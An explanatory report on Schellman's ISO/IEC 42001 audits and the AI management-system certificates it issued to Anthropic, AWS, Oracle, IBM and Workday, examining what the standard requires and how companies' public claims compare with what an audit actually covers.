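# Schellman's ISO/IEC 42001 certifications of Anthropic, cloud providers and other AI developers

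## How did Schellman come to certify AI companies, and what does its audit examine?

Schellman is an audit firm from Tampa, Florida, that assesses how companies manage information security, personal data and, since 2024, their work with artificial intelligence. It began more than twenty years ago with SOC audits, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls, and now advertises nearly 60 kinds of assessment. One of them leads to a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the companies that hold this certificate.

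The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the voluntary standard in December 2023. Certification covers how an organisation works internally. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), cautions that the certificate does not apply to products or services.

### What the standard requires

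ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) defines a management system as an organisation's connected elements for setting policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. These elements include reporting lines, job responsibilities and planning. An AI management system (AIMS) applies them to AI work. It covers, for example, who may approve a new model, which risks the company has recorded, and who reviews those risks and when. The clause numbers and titles match those of ISO/IEC 27001, the much older information security standard, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse many of its existing processes.

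The binding requirements sit in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4 Context | Determine its role towards its AI systems, whose expectations matter, and where the management system begins and ends |
| 5 Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6 Planning | Design the risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment; set AI objectives |
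| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
| 8 Operation | Carry out what it planned under clause 6 and record the results |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor the system, audit it internally, and have management review it |
| 10 Improvement | Correct nonconformities and keep improving the system |

Annex A adds a list of controls, which are specific measures for managing an organisation's risks. Sigman (2025), a Schellman manager, counts 38 of them under nine objectives in the article *ISO 42001*. They include a channel for staff to report concerns, records of where training data came from, event logs, plans for telling users about incidents, and the division of responsibilities with suppliers. An organisation can leave out a control or add its own, but it must give reasons in a document called the Statement of Applicability.

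How demanding all this is depends heavily on the organisation. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, calls the standard light on detail and notes that companies may decide what to monitor and measure. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, data have quality when they meet the organisation's own requirements for a given context.

The AI risk assessment and the AI system impact assessment, both part of planning, are easy to confuse. In the risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), the organisation lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each item is, and compares the results with its own risk criteria and AI objectives. It must consider consequences for individuals and society, but it judges them by its own criteria. The impact assessment (clause 6.1.4) examines what the system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.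 Schellman's auditors expect organisations to do the impact assessment first, although it has the later clause number. Manimbo and Sigman (2026) explain in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that it shows which risks are worth assessing.

Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes a risk assessment and an impact assessment at StackAware, one of the firm's first clients. StackAware is a small company that advises others on AI risk and relies on OpenAI's models. Its risk assessment identified security weaknesses, political bias, infringement of third parties' copyright, and model collapse, in which a model deteriorates by learning from AI-generated material. Its impact assessment was broader and included the 700,000 litres of fresh water that training GPT-3 had reportedly evaporated and the occupations that AI might eliminate. For Whisper,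 OpenAI's transcription tool, StackAware listed easier public access to trial records as a benefit and scammers imitating officials' voices as a danger, although Whisper turns speech into text and does not generate voices.

StackAware then had to decide what to do about its risks, and it used the four traditional answers:

- It *accepted* that its data might leak to other OpenAI customers, as had happened in a breach in early 2023, because it was too small to negotiate a separate installation.
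- It *avoided* causing model collapse by not training the underlying model.
- It *transferred* part of the copyright risk to OpenAI through the indemnity in OpenAI's terms.
- It *mitigated* the risk that a model would repeat its confidential data, by opting out of training wherever it could.

StackAware left the risk of the leak in place and still got its certificate, because the standard requires an organisation to make and record a reasoned decision about each risk but does not prescribe the decision.

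### How Schellman became a certification body

ISO writes standards but does not audit organisations against them. Private firms called certification bodies, such as Schellman, do the audits and issue the certificates. An accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial. In the United States this is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a subsidiary of the American National Standards Institute, and other countries recognise its accreditations under international agreements.

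Without accreditation, a certificate rests on the auditor's word alone. Sigman complains of the confusion that followed when one organisation claimed to have the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard was out. He writes that to issue accredited certificates, an audit firm must let the accreditation body observe it during an audit, called a witness audit, and review its internal procedures, and that the accreditation body repeats these checks every year.

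ANAB opened its accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, a month after the standard appeared, and 15 certification bodies applied in the following months, according to ANSI. Schellman decided that January to make AI governance a priority. Its accreditation took from the beginning of February to about the end of September, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, which draws on an interview with the firm's chief executive, Avani Desai.

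Schellman first audited Evisort, a company now part of Workday that sold software that uses AI to read and draft contracts. Evisort had called Schellman soon after the standard came out. It wanted a certificate quickly because its customers' risk committees were questioning its models, and it expected certification to shorten those conversations. Its team started with the information security and privacy certificates it already held and looked for the gaps. Schellman's *Client Journey* (2024) records that senior managers attended the meetings, which the auditors took as a sign that more than one person was running the system. During the audit, ANAB watched the auditors, gave them feedback and watched them adjust, over several rounds. It then repeated the process at StackAware, whose founder, Walter Haydock, had seen Desai in a webinar and written to her on LinkedIn. Finally, ANAB visited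 Schellman's offices to inspect the firm's own policies and procedures.

Nobody, including ANAB, had done this before, and Schellman and ANAB disagreed about how much clients had to disclose. Desai told Accounting Today that the process at first required clients to make their algorithms transparent. She objected that few companies would agree, because algorithms are often proprietary, and that a framework should not stifle innovation. She said of ANAB's staff, "they're not practitioners". ANAB eventually accepted that this was an intellectual property matter. That settled what clients had to hand over, but left the harder problem of how an auditor should deal with bias or hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) without seeing the proprietary parts of the system. Accounting Today describes some back and forth on this but no clear solution. The article gives only Desai's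 account and includes no comment from ANAB.

In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a rulebook for firms that certify AI management systems, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists it among the requirements for accreditation. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces it alongside ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. Before an audit, the certification body must ask the client whether any relevant information, including source code and raw data, is too confidential to show. If the certification body decides it cannot audit the management system adequately without that material, the audit must wait until the client grants suitable access. Schellman's position therefore still holds in part. Clients have no general duty to disclose their algorithms,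 but they have no automatic right to withhold them either. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to have worked full-time for at least four years in IT or data protection, and for at least one year with AI systems.

Schellman (2024), the first certification body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, announced its accreditation on 24 September 2024. Desai told Accounting Today that 26 clients had already signed contracts. She sorted the interested companies into those adding AI to existing services, AI developers, and those running models built for their own use. One client, a large property company, did not fit neatly into any of these groups. Its AI could work out how much floor space a tenant really needs, and tenants might worry about the data collection involved. The British certifier BSI (2026) announced ANAB accreditation in March 2026, and the US firm ControlCase followed in August.

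### The audit, step by step

**Scope and role.** The client first decides whether to seek certification for the whole company or only a part, in which case "the organisation" in the standard means that part. It also declares its role. An AI producer develops AI systems, an AI provider offers products or services that contain them, and an AI user uses them; one company can be all three. The role determines how much of each control falls to the client. For example, a company that sells a product built on someone else's model shares responsibility for the model's development with the developer, and has to cover its own side through the way it manages suppliers. According to Manimbo and Sigman, the scope that Schellman finally certifies is very explicit, stating the client's role and the function that the AI supports, and naming the AI systems. The rules that NABCB reproduces give some protection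 against a scope drawn too conveniently, because they require the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

**Preparation.** Schellman tells prospective clients that the standard requires an internal audit every year, and one before the first Stage 1 external audit. Beforehand, many also pay for an optional gap assessment (or readiness assessment), which compares what they have in place with what the standard requires.

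StackAware rehearsed for its audit, and Haydock recommends doing so. In Schellman's case study of the audit, which is promotional but fairly detailed, he recalls that the rehearsal exposed a problem with his company's policies and procedures. The company kept them as structured data, which was convenient for software but nearly unreadable for an outsider, so it had to find a way to export them as ordinary documents. Haydock also advises hiring the internal auditor from outside the company, since a stranger will question habits that seem normal to the staff, and leaving time between the internal and external audits.

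Schellman helped StackAware decide how to structure its risk register, the running list of risks and treatments, when there were almost no certified impact assessments to copy. This help comes close to consultancy, which the impartiality rules forbid certification bodies from giving their clients.

In Stage 1, the auditors read the scope, policies, risk and impact assessment methods, and Statement of Applicability to judge whether the management system, as designed, could meet the standard. This takes one or two days, according to Tamura (2025) in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Schellman reports weak points as "areas of concern", which the client can fix before they become formal findings. The next stage usually follows four to twelve weeks later. If the gap exceeds six months, the auditors may have to repeat Stage 1.

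In **Stage 2**, the auditors test whether the client follows its own documentation. They interview staff and watch processes. They also review completed risk and impact assessments, the Annex A controls within scope, the internal audit and the minutes of management reviews. Tamura says this stage takes three to nine days or more, while Sigman says one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditors examine a sample of the evidence and must say so in their report.

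At StackAware, much of this happened before the official week of fieldwork. Haydock put his evidence in Google Drive folders and controlled the permissions, so that Schellman could open confidential files while a cleaned version remained public. He asked the auditors to start reading a week ahead. Zuby Alikhan, the Schellman senior associate who led the review, left questions as comments in the files, and Haydock answered them there. Alikhan saved for the meetings only the questions that needed a demonstration or a longer discussion. He acknowledges that the standard was new to both of them. StackAware was an easy client in this respect because it was tiny and its founder knew the subject professionally and made the audit his priority. A large cloud provider has many more people to interview and systems to sample.

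**Findings and decision.** If the auditors find that the client fails a requirement, they record a nonconformity against it, with the evidence, and grade it major or minor. They may also note opportunities for improvement, but they may not record a nonconformity as one or tell the client how to fix it. The client has to analyse the cause and propose a correction. For a minor nonconformity, Schellman only has to accept the client's plan before issuing the certificate. For a major one, it has to verify the correction first, and if that takes more than six months from the end of Stage 2, the auditors have to repeat Stage 2. Haydock also received findings, and Alikhan praises him for acting on them after each review, but the case study does not list them.

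The audit team only recommends. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit makes the decision.

A certificate lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision, and then once each calendar year. This audit takes about a third as long as the original, by Tamura's figures, and covers only a sample of the controls. The auditors always check what the client did about earlier nonconformities, how it handles complaints, what has changed, and how it refers to its certificate in public. A full recertification audit must take place before the certificate expires. If a client refuses these audits, or seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which is invalid during the suspension.

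The client's work continues between audits. When Haydock spoke to Schellman, Google was adding AI features to its office software, and StackAware was running a risk and impact assessment on those features.

### What a certificate states, and how to check one

Under the general rules, a certificate lists the holder and its location, the standard and its edition, the scope of activities, products and services, the dates, an identification number and the certification body. For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 adds the version of the Statement of Applicability that the certificate is based on and a notice that the holder may not use the certificate to label products, processes or services.

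Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft shows the firm's format, although it covers information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and not AI. It states that Microsoft operates a management system that conforms to the standard, and then sets out the scope. The original registration dates from November 2011. Schellman issued this version, number 14A, in May 2024, and it expires in June 2026. Because a certification body can issue a new version in the middle of a cycle, adding three years to the issue date may give the wrong expiry date.

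A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a company that sells automation software, is an example of a full ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It was issued by A-LIGN, a different certification body from Schellman, and runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. Its scope includes all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers on cloud systems it manages, including its own models and those it obtains through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The certificate lists the company's roles as AI provider and AI user, and refers to version 1.2 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 4 June 2025. In small print at the foot, A-LIGN states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified.

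Anyone can check a Schellman certificate in the firm's online directory, which can be searched by company name, certificate number or standard. Checking is worthwhile even if a company supplies a genuine-looking PDF, because the PDF does not change when the certificate lapses. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* says the directory's status field will show any suspension. Under the rules, a certification body must also confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, with exceptions for cases such as security. The audit report is confidential, and the certificate gives only the version number of the Statement of Applicability, so customers have to ask the company which controls it left out or what the auditors found.

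## What did Anthropic have certified, and how did it present the result?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, was an early client for Schellman's new certificate. On 13 January 2025, less than four months after Schellman announced its accreditation, Anthropic (2025) announced that its AI management system had received accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001. It named Schellman Compliance, LLC as the issuer and ANAB as the body that accredited Schellman. Anthropic used the phrase "for responsible AI" in the headline, but the text makes clear that the certificate covers the management system, and Anthropic did not claim that Schellman had certified Claude.

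The announcement lists four key elements of the framework:

- policies and processes to ensure that Anthropic designs, develops and deploys AI systems in an "ethical, secure and accountable manner"
- "rigorous testing and monitoring" to verify that systems behave as intended and to address possible negative impacts early
- transparency measures that give users and other stakeholders appropriate information
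- established roles, responsibilities and oversight

The list in Anthropic's announcement largely follows the standard's own requirements, so almost any company with this certificate could publish a similar one. The announcement does not mention which risks Anthropic assessed, which controls it left out, or whether the auditors recorded any nonconformities. StackAware let Schellman publish much of its reasoning, risk by risk. But StackAware sells advice on AI risk and benefits from publishing its reasoning, while Anthropic has more to keep confidential.

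Anthropic also called itself "one of the first frontier AI labs", the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to achieve the certification. This is plausible, since *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, dates the start of accredited certification to 2024–2025, though it describes the evidence on adoption as thin. There are few frontier labs, so any that had a certificate by January 2025 could have said the same. Being early suggests that Anthropic gave certification some priority, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic did in the audit.

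### The link to Anthropic's own safety policies

Anthropic wrote that the certification "builds on" its existing safety work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy and Constitutional AI. The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary commitment to add stronger safeguards when its models reach certain capability levels. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles.

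Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's later descriptions of the certificate say that Schellman audited the Responsible Scaling Policy or Constitutional AI. The auditors may well have read the policy, since a company has to show them how it assesses risk and this is Anthropic's best-known document on the subject. But a company sets its own risk criteria, so they would have had little basis for objecting that a capability threshold was too high. They could look at how Anthropic documented its choice of Constitutional AI as a training method, but whether the method gives a model good values is a research question that this kind of audit does not try to answer.

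The Responsible Scaling Policy has also changed since the certification. In the August 2025 edition of its Transparency Hub, an overview of the company's voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2025) described thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomous AI research. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. If Schellman examined the policy for the original certificate, it examined an older version, but a later surveillance audit may have looked at the changes.

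### What the certificate covers

The scope statement on Anthropic's certificate should show whether the management system covers the training of new models or only the products built on them, which roles Anthropic declared, and whether the scope includes Claude when customers use it through another company's cloud. The announcement, Anthropic's help page on certifications and the certification entry in its Transparency Hub do not reproduce the scope wording, so a customer who needs it has to get the certificate itself. Anthropic says the certificate is available in its Trust Center, where it keeps compliance documents. Customers can separately check whether the certificate is still valid in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*.

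In November 2026, Anthropic's help page listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, which developers use to build on Claude. The other credentials were ISO 27001, SOC 2 reports and a configuration suited to US health privacy law. For consumer products, including the Free, Pro and Max plans, the page refers readers to a separate article. The page is easy to misread as a statement of the certification's scope.

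This arrangement suits business customers, who usually ask for such credentials before they buy. It does not show whether the management system covers consumer products or every commercial product. A company can have one management system for all its AI work and mention the certificate only where buyers look for it.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates covering model development as well as products. They cite a document from each company but do not quote either scope statement. Anthropic's announcement mentions how the company designs and develops AI systems, which is consistent with the claim but does not by itself prove it.

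OpenAI has published a little more about the scope of its certification. In June 2026 its security page listed ISO/IEC 42001 among its accreditations and described a management system covering its consumer and business AI products and models, with AI producer among OpenAI's roles. But in November 2026 the introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* named ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 and left out 42001. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which frameworks cover which products, also has no column for 42001. These omissions do not show that OpenAI lacks the certificate. Anthropic's help page is also incomplete, since it does not show what Anthropic's certificate covers.

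### The record since January 2025

The next dated public record is the *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association whose registry lets customers look up technology companies' security and AI assessments. The ISO/IEC 42001 entry gives 21 October 2025 as the date it was "created or renewed". In March 2026 the entry appeared under STAR Level 2, the registry's category for third-party audits. The entry does not give the certification body, scope or expiry date.

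Anthropic's listing in the registry began on the same October day, so the date more likely reflects the company registering a certificate it already held than having just passed its first surveillance audit.

Anthropic's announcement does not give the date of the certification decision. The dates in the following schedule are all inferred from the usual three-year cycle, assuming the decision came between 24 September 2024, when Schellman announced its accreditation, and Anthropic's announcement.

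| Event | Inferred timing |
|---|---|
| Certification decision | Between 24 September 2024 and 13 January 2025 |
| Deadline for the first surveillance audit | Between late September 2025 and mid-January 2026 |
| Next surveillance audit | During 2026 |
| Expiry, with a recertification audit beforehand | Between late September 2027 and mid-January 2028 |

The certification entry in the July 2026 Transparency Hub does not mention a surveillance audit, a reissued certificate or a change of scope. This is weak evidence of whether any of these occurred, because companies have little reason to announce a routine audit and the audit reports are confidential. Anthropic's help page still listed the certificate in November 2026, almost two years after the announcement. That suggests the certificate remained in force, although only Schellman can confirm this.

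Anthropic has since applied to sell shares to the public. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, connect its commitment to AI safety with its legal form as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. They also describe the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect a majority of the board. They do not mention ISO/IEC 42001, but a prospectus cover is an unlikely place for such a certificate.

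### How far an audit can support Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's central claim is that the certificate provides "independent validation" that the company has implemented a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. Most of this claim is well supported. Schellman is an accredited outside firm, and its Stage 2 audit tests practice as well as documents, so "implemented" is fair.

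The word "comprehensive" is harder to justify from a certificate alone, because auditors do not grade how thorough a management system is. A company can also pass without reducing every risk it found, as StackAware did.

Anthropic says that its framework includes testing and monitoring "to verify systems behave as intended". An auditor can check a sample of records to see whether the tests took place, who reviewed the results and what the company did about problems. That supports a claim that Anthropic has a testing process, but not that Schellman verified Claude's behaviour. Anthropic never made the second claim, though a hurried reader could easily take it from the sentence. Describing the testing as "rigorous" is also Anthropic's own judgement, since companies choose what to measure.

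According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate attests that an organisation has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a method for AI that controls physical systems such as robotaxis, likewise states that the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. Its method therefore adds a separate diagnosis of the technical system and leaves the auditor's finding on the management system unchanged.

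Evidence about how Claude behaves has to come from sources other than the certification. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists tests by outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR, separately from the company's certifications. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which describe particular threats and safeguards and assess the overall level of risk.

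The words "ethical" and "appropriate" in the announcement raise a similar difficulty. An auditor can establish that Anthropic has an AI policy and gives users information about its systems, but the standard largely leaves the company to judge whether the policy is ethical and whether the information is sufficient for a particular user.

"Established roles, responsibilities and oversight" seems the easiest claim to audit, because auditors can read the assignments and interview the people who hold them. But Bodkin and colleagues argue that an audit of management processes does not show whether those people understand the work they approve. They cite Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic used "led" to mean that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves the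 result. The human could do all of that without understanding the code in detail.

Their remedy is a different kind of audit, in which an independent auditor would choose an important piece of research and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, development that depended on it would stop until they could. ISO/IEC 42001 requires competent staff but not an oral examination of this kind, and an engineer can be fully qualified for a job and still approve a change they do not understand.

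Anthropic's later wording goes further than the announcement. In the August 2025 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says accredited certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks", and gives ISO/IEC 42001 as its example. Elsewhere in the hub, it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework for managing potential catastrophic risks. The July 2026 edition also describes the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements and which covers dangers such as AI sabotage and loss of control. A reader could reasonably conclude that Schellman had validated both documents. The announcement supports only the claim that Schellman certified the AI management system, and Anthropic made it eleven months before publishing the Frontier Compliance Framework.

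## Which cloud providers and other developers did Schellman certify, and for what?

Several of Schellman's other large clients have published more about what their certificates cover than Anthropic has. The table lists five large companies that have named Schellman as their certification body. It leaves out Evisort and StackAware, the early clients whose audits ANAB observed.

| Organisation | Certificate announced | What the management system covers | Published audit result |
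|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 26 November 2024 | Four AI services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | No findings in the surveillance audit of November 2025 |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | Announcement does not give the scope wording | None |
| Workday | 12 June 2025 | Most of its business software | None |
| IBM | By 3 October 2025 | Granite language models | "Zero non-conformities"; in a later post, "zero major non-conformities" |
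| Oracle | By March 2026 | Five separate systems: cloud AI services, health, life sciences, Fusion applications and NetSuite | None |

The results in the last column come from the companies themselves, and a company can keep quiet about an audit that went less well.

### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate two months after Schellman's accreditation. The certificate covers four services. Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to AI models, including other developers' models, to build their own applications. Amazon Q Business answers employees' questions using their company's documents. Textract extracts text from scanned pages, and Transcribe turns speech into text.

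In its announcement, AWS called itself "the first major cloud service provider to announce" accredited certification for AI services. It did announce before its two largest rivals. Google Cloud announced its certificate three weeks later, and Microsoft announced its first in March 2025. AWS News' *AWS achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System accredited certification* (2024), a short digest of the announcement, changes "announce" to "achieve", which is a stronger claim because a rival could have held a certificate for weeks before announcing it.

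AWS was otherwise fairly restrained. It said an outside body had confirmed that the company takes "proactive steps" to manage the risks and opportunities of its AI work, which is roughly what an audit of a management system can support. The announcement also quotes Tim Tutt, a vice-president at the data company Snowflake, an AWS customer that has to reassure its own customers. He correctly describes the certificate as a sign that a company has a management system, but then refers to AWS's "ISO 42001 certified services". This is inaccurate because Schellman certified the system AWS uses to manage those services, not the services themselves.

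A year later AWS had its first surveillance audit, the smaller yearly check on a sample of the controls. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (AWS News, 26 February 2026) reports that AWS completed the audit in November 2025 "with no findings". This is a good result, and more than most certified companies disclose. But Patil does not define "findings", so the auditors may still have suggested improvements.

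It is hard to find out which services are in scope now. Patil names the original four when he describes the 2024 certificate, but does not list what the 2025 audit covered. For a full list of services certified under ISO standards, he refers readers to AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* page. That page, last updated on 1 June 2026, lists well over a hundred services and seven ISO standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The list includes Rekognition, which analyses images, and SageMaker AI, a service for building and running models, but they are there for other standards, so their inclusion doesn't show that the AI certificate covers them.

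According to AWS's FAQ page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the certificate lists the services it covers. Customers can download it from AWS Artifact, the part of their account that holds compliance documents. AWS may well have added services since 2024, so it's worth checking the current certificate for any service a customer depends on.

### Oracle

Oracle, which sells databases, cloud computing and business software, divides its AI work among several management systems. An undated Oracle post lists five that Schellman certified for Oracle America, Inc.

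| Management system | What Oracle lists under it |
|---|---|
| Oracle Cloud Infrastructure AI services | Data Science, Document Understanding, Generative AI, Generative AI Agents, Language, Speech, Vision |
| Health Services | No named products; Oracle's roles are AI provider and AI producer |
| Life Sciences Services | Clinical Suite, Remote Data Capture, Clinical One Suite, Argus, Argus Cloud |
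| SaaS on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure | Development, engineering and operations for Fusion Cloud Applications, Oracle's main range of business software |
| NetSuite | NetSuite, SuiteProjects Pro, Connectors, and a tool for configuring products and quoting prices |

The post states Oracle's roles only for the Health system, which is also the only system for which the post names no products. Because Oracle produces AI for health care, it cannot leave the developer's share of the controls to a supplier. The certificates should list Oracle's roles in the other four systems. Oracle says customers can get the certificates from the auditor or through their account team.

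Oracle does not explain the division into five. One likely reason is that the businesses face very different risks. Argus handles reports of drugs' side effects, where an error could hide a danger to patients, while an error in a NetSuite price quotation mainly costs somebody money. Separate systems let each business assess its own risks, though a buyer then has more scopes to read.

The date of Oracle's certification is uncertain. The only dated evidence is a March 2026 post, *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)* (Menhinick and Faini, 2026), which also names Schellman. Schellman had therefore issued at least some of the certification by then, but neither post gives the date of the decision or the result of the audit. The March post places Oracle "among the first group of cloud providers to pursue it", and "pursue" is loose enough for this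 to be true even though AWS had announced its certificate more than fifteen months earlier.

They also write that Oracle achieved certification for its "AI services portfolio". The list of five systems is more useful because customers can use it to check whether a particular product is in scope. They say the standard rests on nine core principles, including that decisions "remain unbiased" and that a company can explain its systems' outputs to users. These are reasonable aims for a company to adopt, but the audit did not confirm that Oracle had achieved them. Google Cloud is plainer on this point, writing on its page about the standard that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls".

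Oracle's undated post is more useful on how the company handles AI from outside suppliers. Oracle gives new AI systems an early technical review, which covers intended use, training data, accuracy, fairness and human control, among other things, and a security review before they go into production. It says it takes corrective measures when its evaluations identify potential bias or harmful content in its "proprietary AI systems". For other companies' models that it builds into its services, it refers customers to the documentation that developers often publish on design, training and testing. So Oracle may have scrutinized two models in the same certified cloud service to quite different degrees.

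### IBM

IBM's certificate concerns a single family of models, Granite, which are language models for businesses released under an open licence that lets anyone download, change and reuse them. Gauthier and Leist announce in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that Schellman certified the AI management system behind these models. Their post is undated, but the press was quoting Schellman's statement about the certification by 3 October 2025.

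In the announcement's headline, IBM is the first *major* open-source model developer with the certificate. The summary below drops "major", and Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, calls IBM only "one of the first". Her version is the safest, and she had no commercial reason to understate a client's achievement.

Gauthier and Leist also stress that the process took under three months. If they mean the audit alone, that is an ordinary pace for its two stages. It would be fast if it included building the management system, though IBM already had a system for tracking the origin and licences of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data.

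Gauthier and Leist report "zero non-conformities" in IBM's audit, but Le Hors and Leist, in a later post, *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, report "zero major non-conformities". Derek Leist, who manages IBM's programme for AI security, safety and governance, co-wrote both posts, so the change is unlikely to be an outsider's misunderstanding.

The word "major" makes the claim much weaker, because an audit with no major nonconformities may still have found several minor ones. For example, the auditors might have found that IBM had not updated one impact assessment after changing a model. A lapse of that size would not have prevented IBM from being certified.

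Both statements can be true, because an audit with no nonconformities also has no major ones. But a company with a perfect result has little reason to say only that it had no major nonconformities, so the later wording casts some doubt on the earlier claim. The second post could also refer to a later audit, although it mentions only one. The certificate would look the same in every case. A few minor nonconformities would not be embarrassing in a first audit against a new standard, and IBM could resolve the uncertainty by saying how many there were.

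#### From a certified management system to "certified models"

IBM's certificate also shows how easily the certification of a management system can be reported as a certification of models. In the TechRepublic article *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, Crouse (2025) reported that the Granite 4.0 models were the first in the world to be "ISO 42001 certified and cryptographically signed". She attributed the certification to ISO, which issues no certificates, and wrote that Schellman had "assisted" IBM, which an independent auditor must not do.

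Crouse cited IBM for the claim about the models, and IBM's wording made the mistake easy to make. Gauthier and Leist correctly name the management system as what was certified, but then write that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models". They also quote David Cox, IBM's vice-president for AI models, who welcomes the certification "for our flagship Granite models" and calls Granite the first open model family to meet that standard.

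The pairing with cryptographic signatures makes the error clearer. A signature belongs to one file, and anyone who downloads a Granite model can use it to check that the file came from IBM and that nobody has altered it since. The certificate concerns the way IBM develops its models, so it can continue to apply when IBM replaces one version with the next, without Schellman examining the new model first. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* already includes instructions for verifying Granite 5.0 models, and it now correctly describes the certificate as belonging to the Granite AI management system for the language models. This wording does not cover IBM's Granite models that forecast time series.

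Gauthier and Leist describe the signatures, the tests against real-world threats and the open benchmarks for safety and bias as going "beyond certification requirements". Those tests are a good starting point for readers who want to know how a Granite model behaves. Le Hors and Leist present a checklist that IBM has published for open-source AI projects, based on the core practices the Granite team uses to carry out its internal management system. The checklist gives outsiders some idea of what the certified system involves, though it is not the audited documentation.

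### Workday

Workday sells software for managing staff and money to more than 11,000 organisations. Workday (2025) announced two assessments in a press release on 12 June 2025 and called both "accreditations". The correct term for ISO/IEC 42001 is certification, because ANAB gave Schellman the accreditation.

The other assessment measured Workday against the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The release names Schellman and the security firm Coalfire together as the assessors, but it is fairly clear from their quoted statements that Coalfire did this one. Danny Manimbo of Schellman refers to the ISO certification, while Mandy Pote of Coalfire refers to Workday's AI risk practices. Pote says Workday explained the design of its AI programme and supplied documentation and evidence. She does not mention any product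 testing, so this assessment also seems to have been an examination of governance.

Workday overstated its case when it claimed that this step "directly addresses any concerns" about how the company identifies and mitigates AI risks to human rights and safety. A rejected job applicant may suspect that software treated them unfairly, but neither assessment was designed to examine that individual decision.

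Workday's *Our compliance programme* lists the products in scope, which the press release does not. The ISO/IEC 42001 entry covers human capital management, payroll, workforce and talent management, financial management, spend management, planning, analytics, the employee survey tool Peakon, software for universities, the underlying platform and its extensions, and contract management with document intelligence. Workday's contract software came from Evisort, the subject of Schellman's first audit. TrustCloud (2024), whose software Evisort used to prepare, announced Evisort's own certificate in October 2024.

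Workday's scope for ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out HiredScore, which applies AI to recruiting and internal job moves, and Sana, whose products include AI agents, though both are in its scope for information security (ISO 27001). Workday does not explain why. It bought both companies, and newly acquired products often take time to bring into an existing management system. Even so, AI used in recruiting can seriously harm individuals, and an employer who has read only the press release would probably assume that the certificate covers it. Workday lists the NIST attestation with a wider scope, Workday, Inc. as a whole.

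### Companies with other or unconfirmed certifiers

The business software companies ServiceNow, Salesforce and Dayforce have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but it is unconfirmed whether Schellman issued them. ServiceNow announced its certificate in December 2025, but *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025) does not name the certification body.

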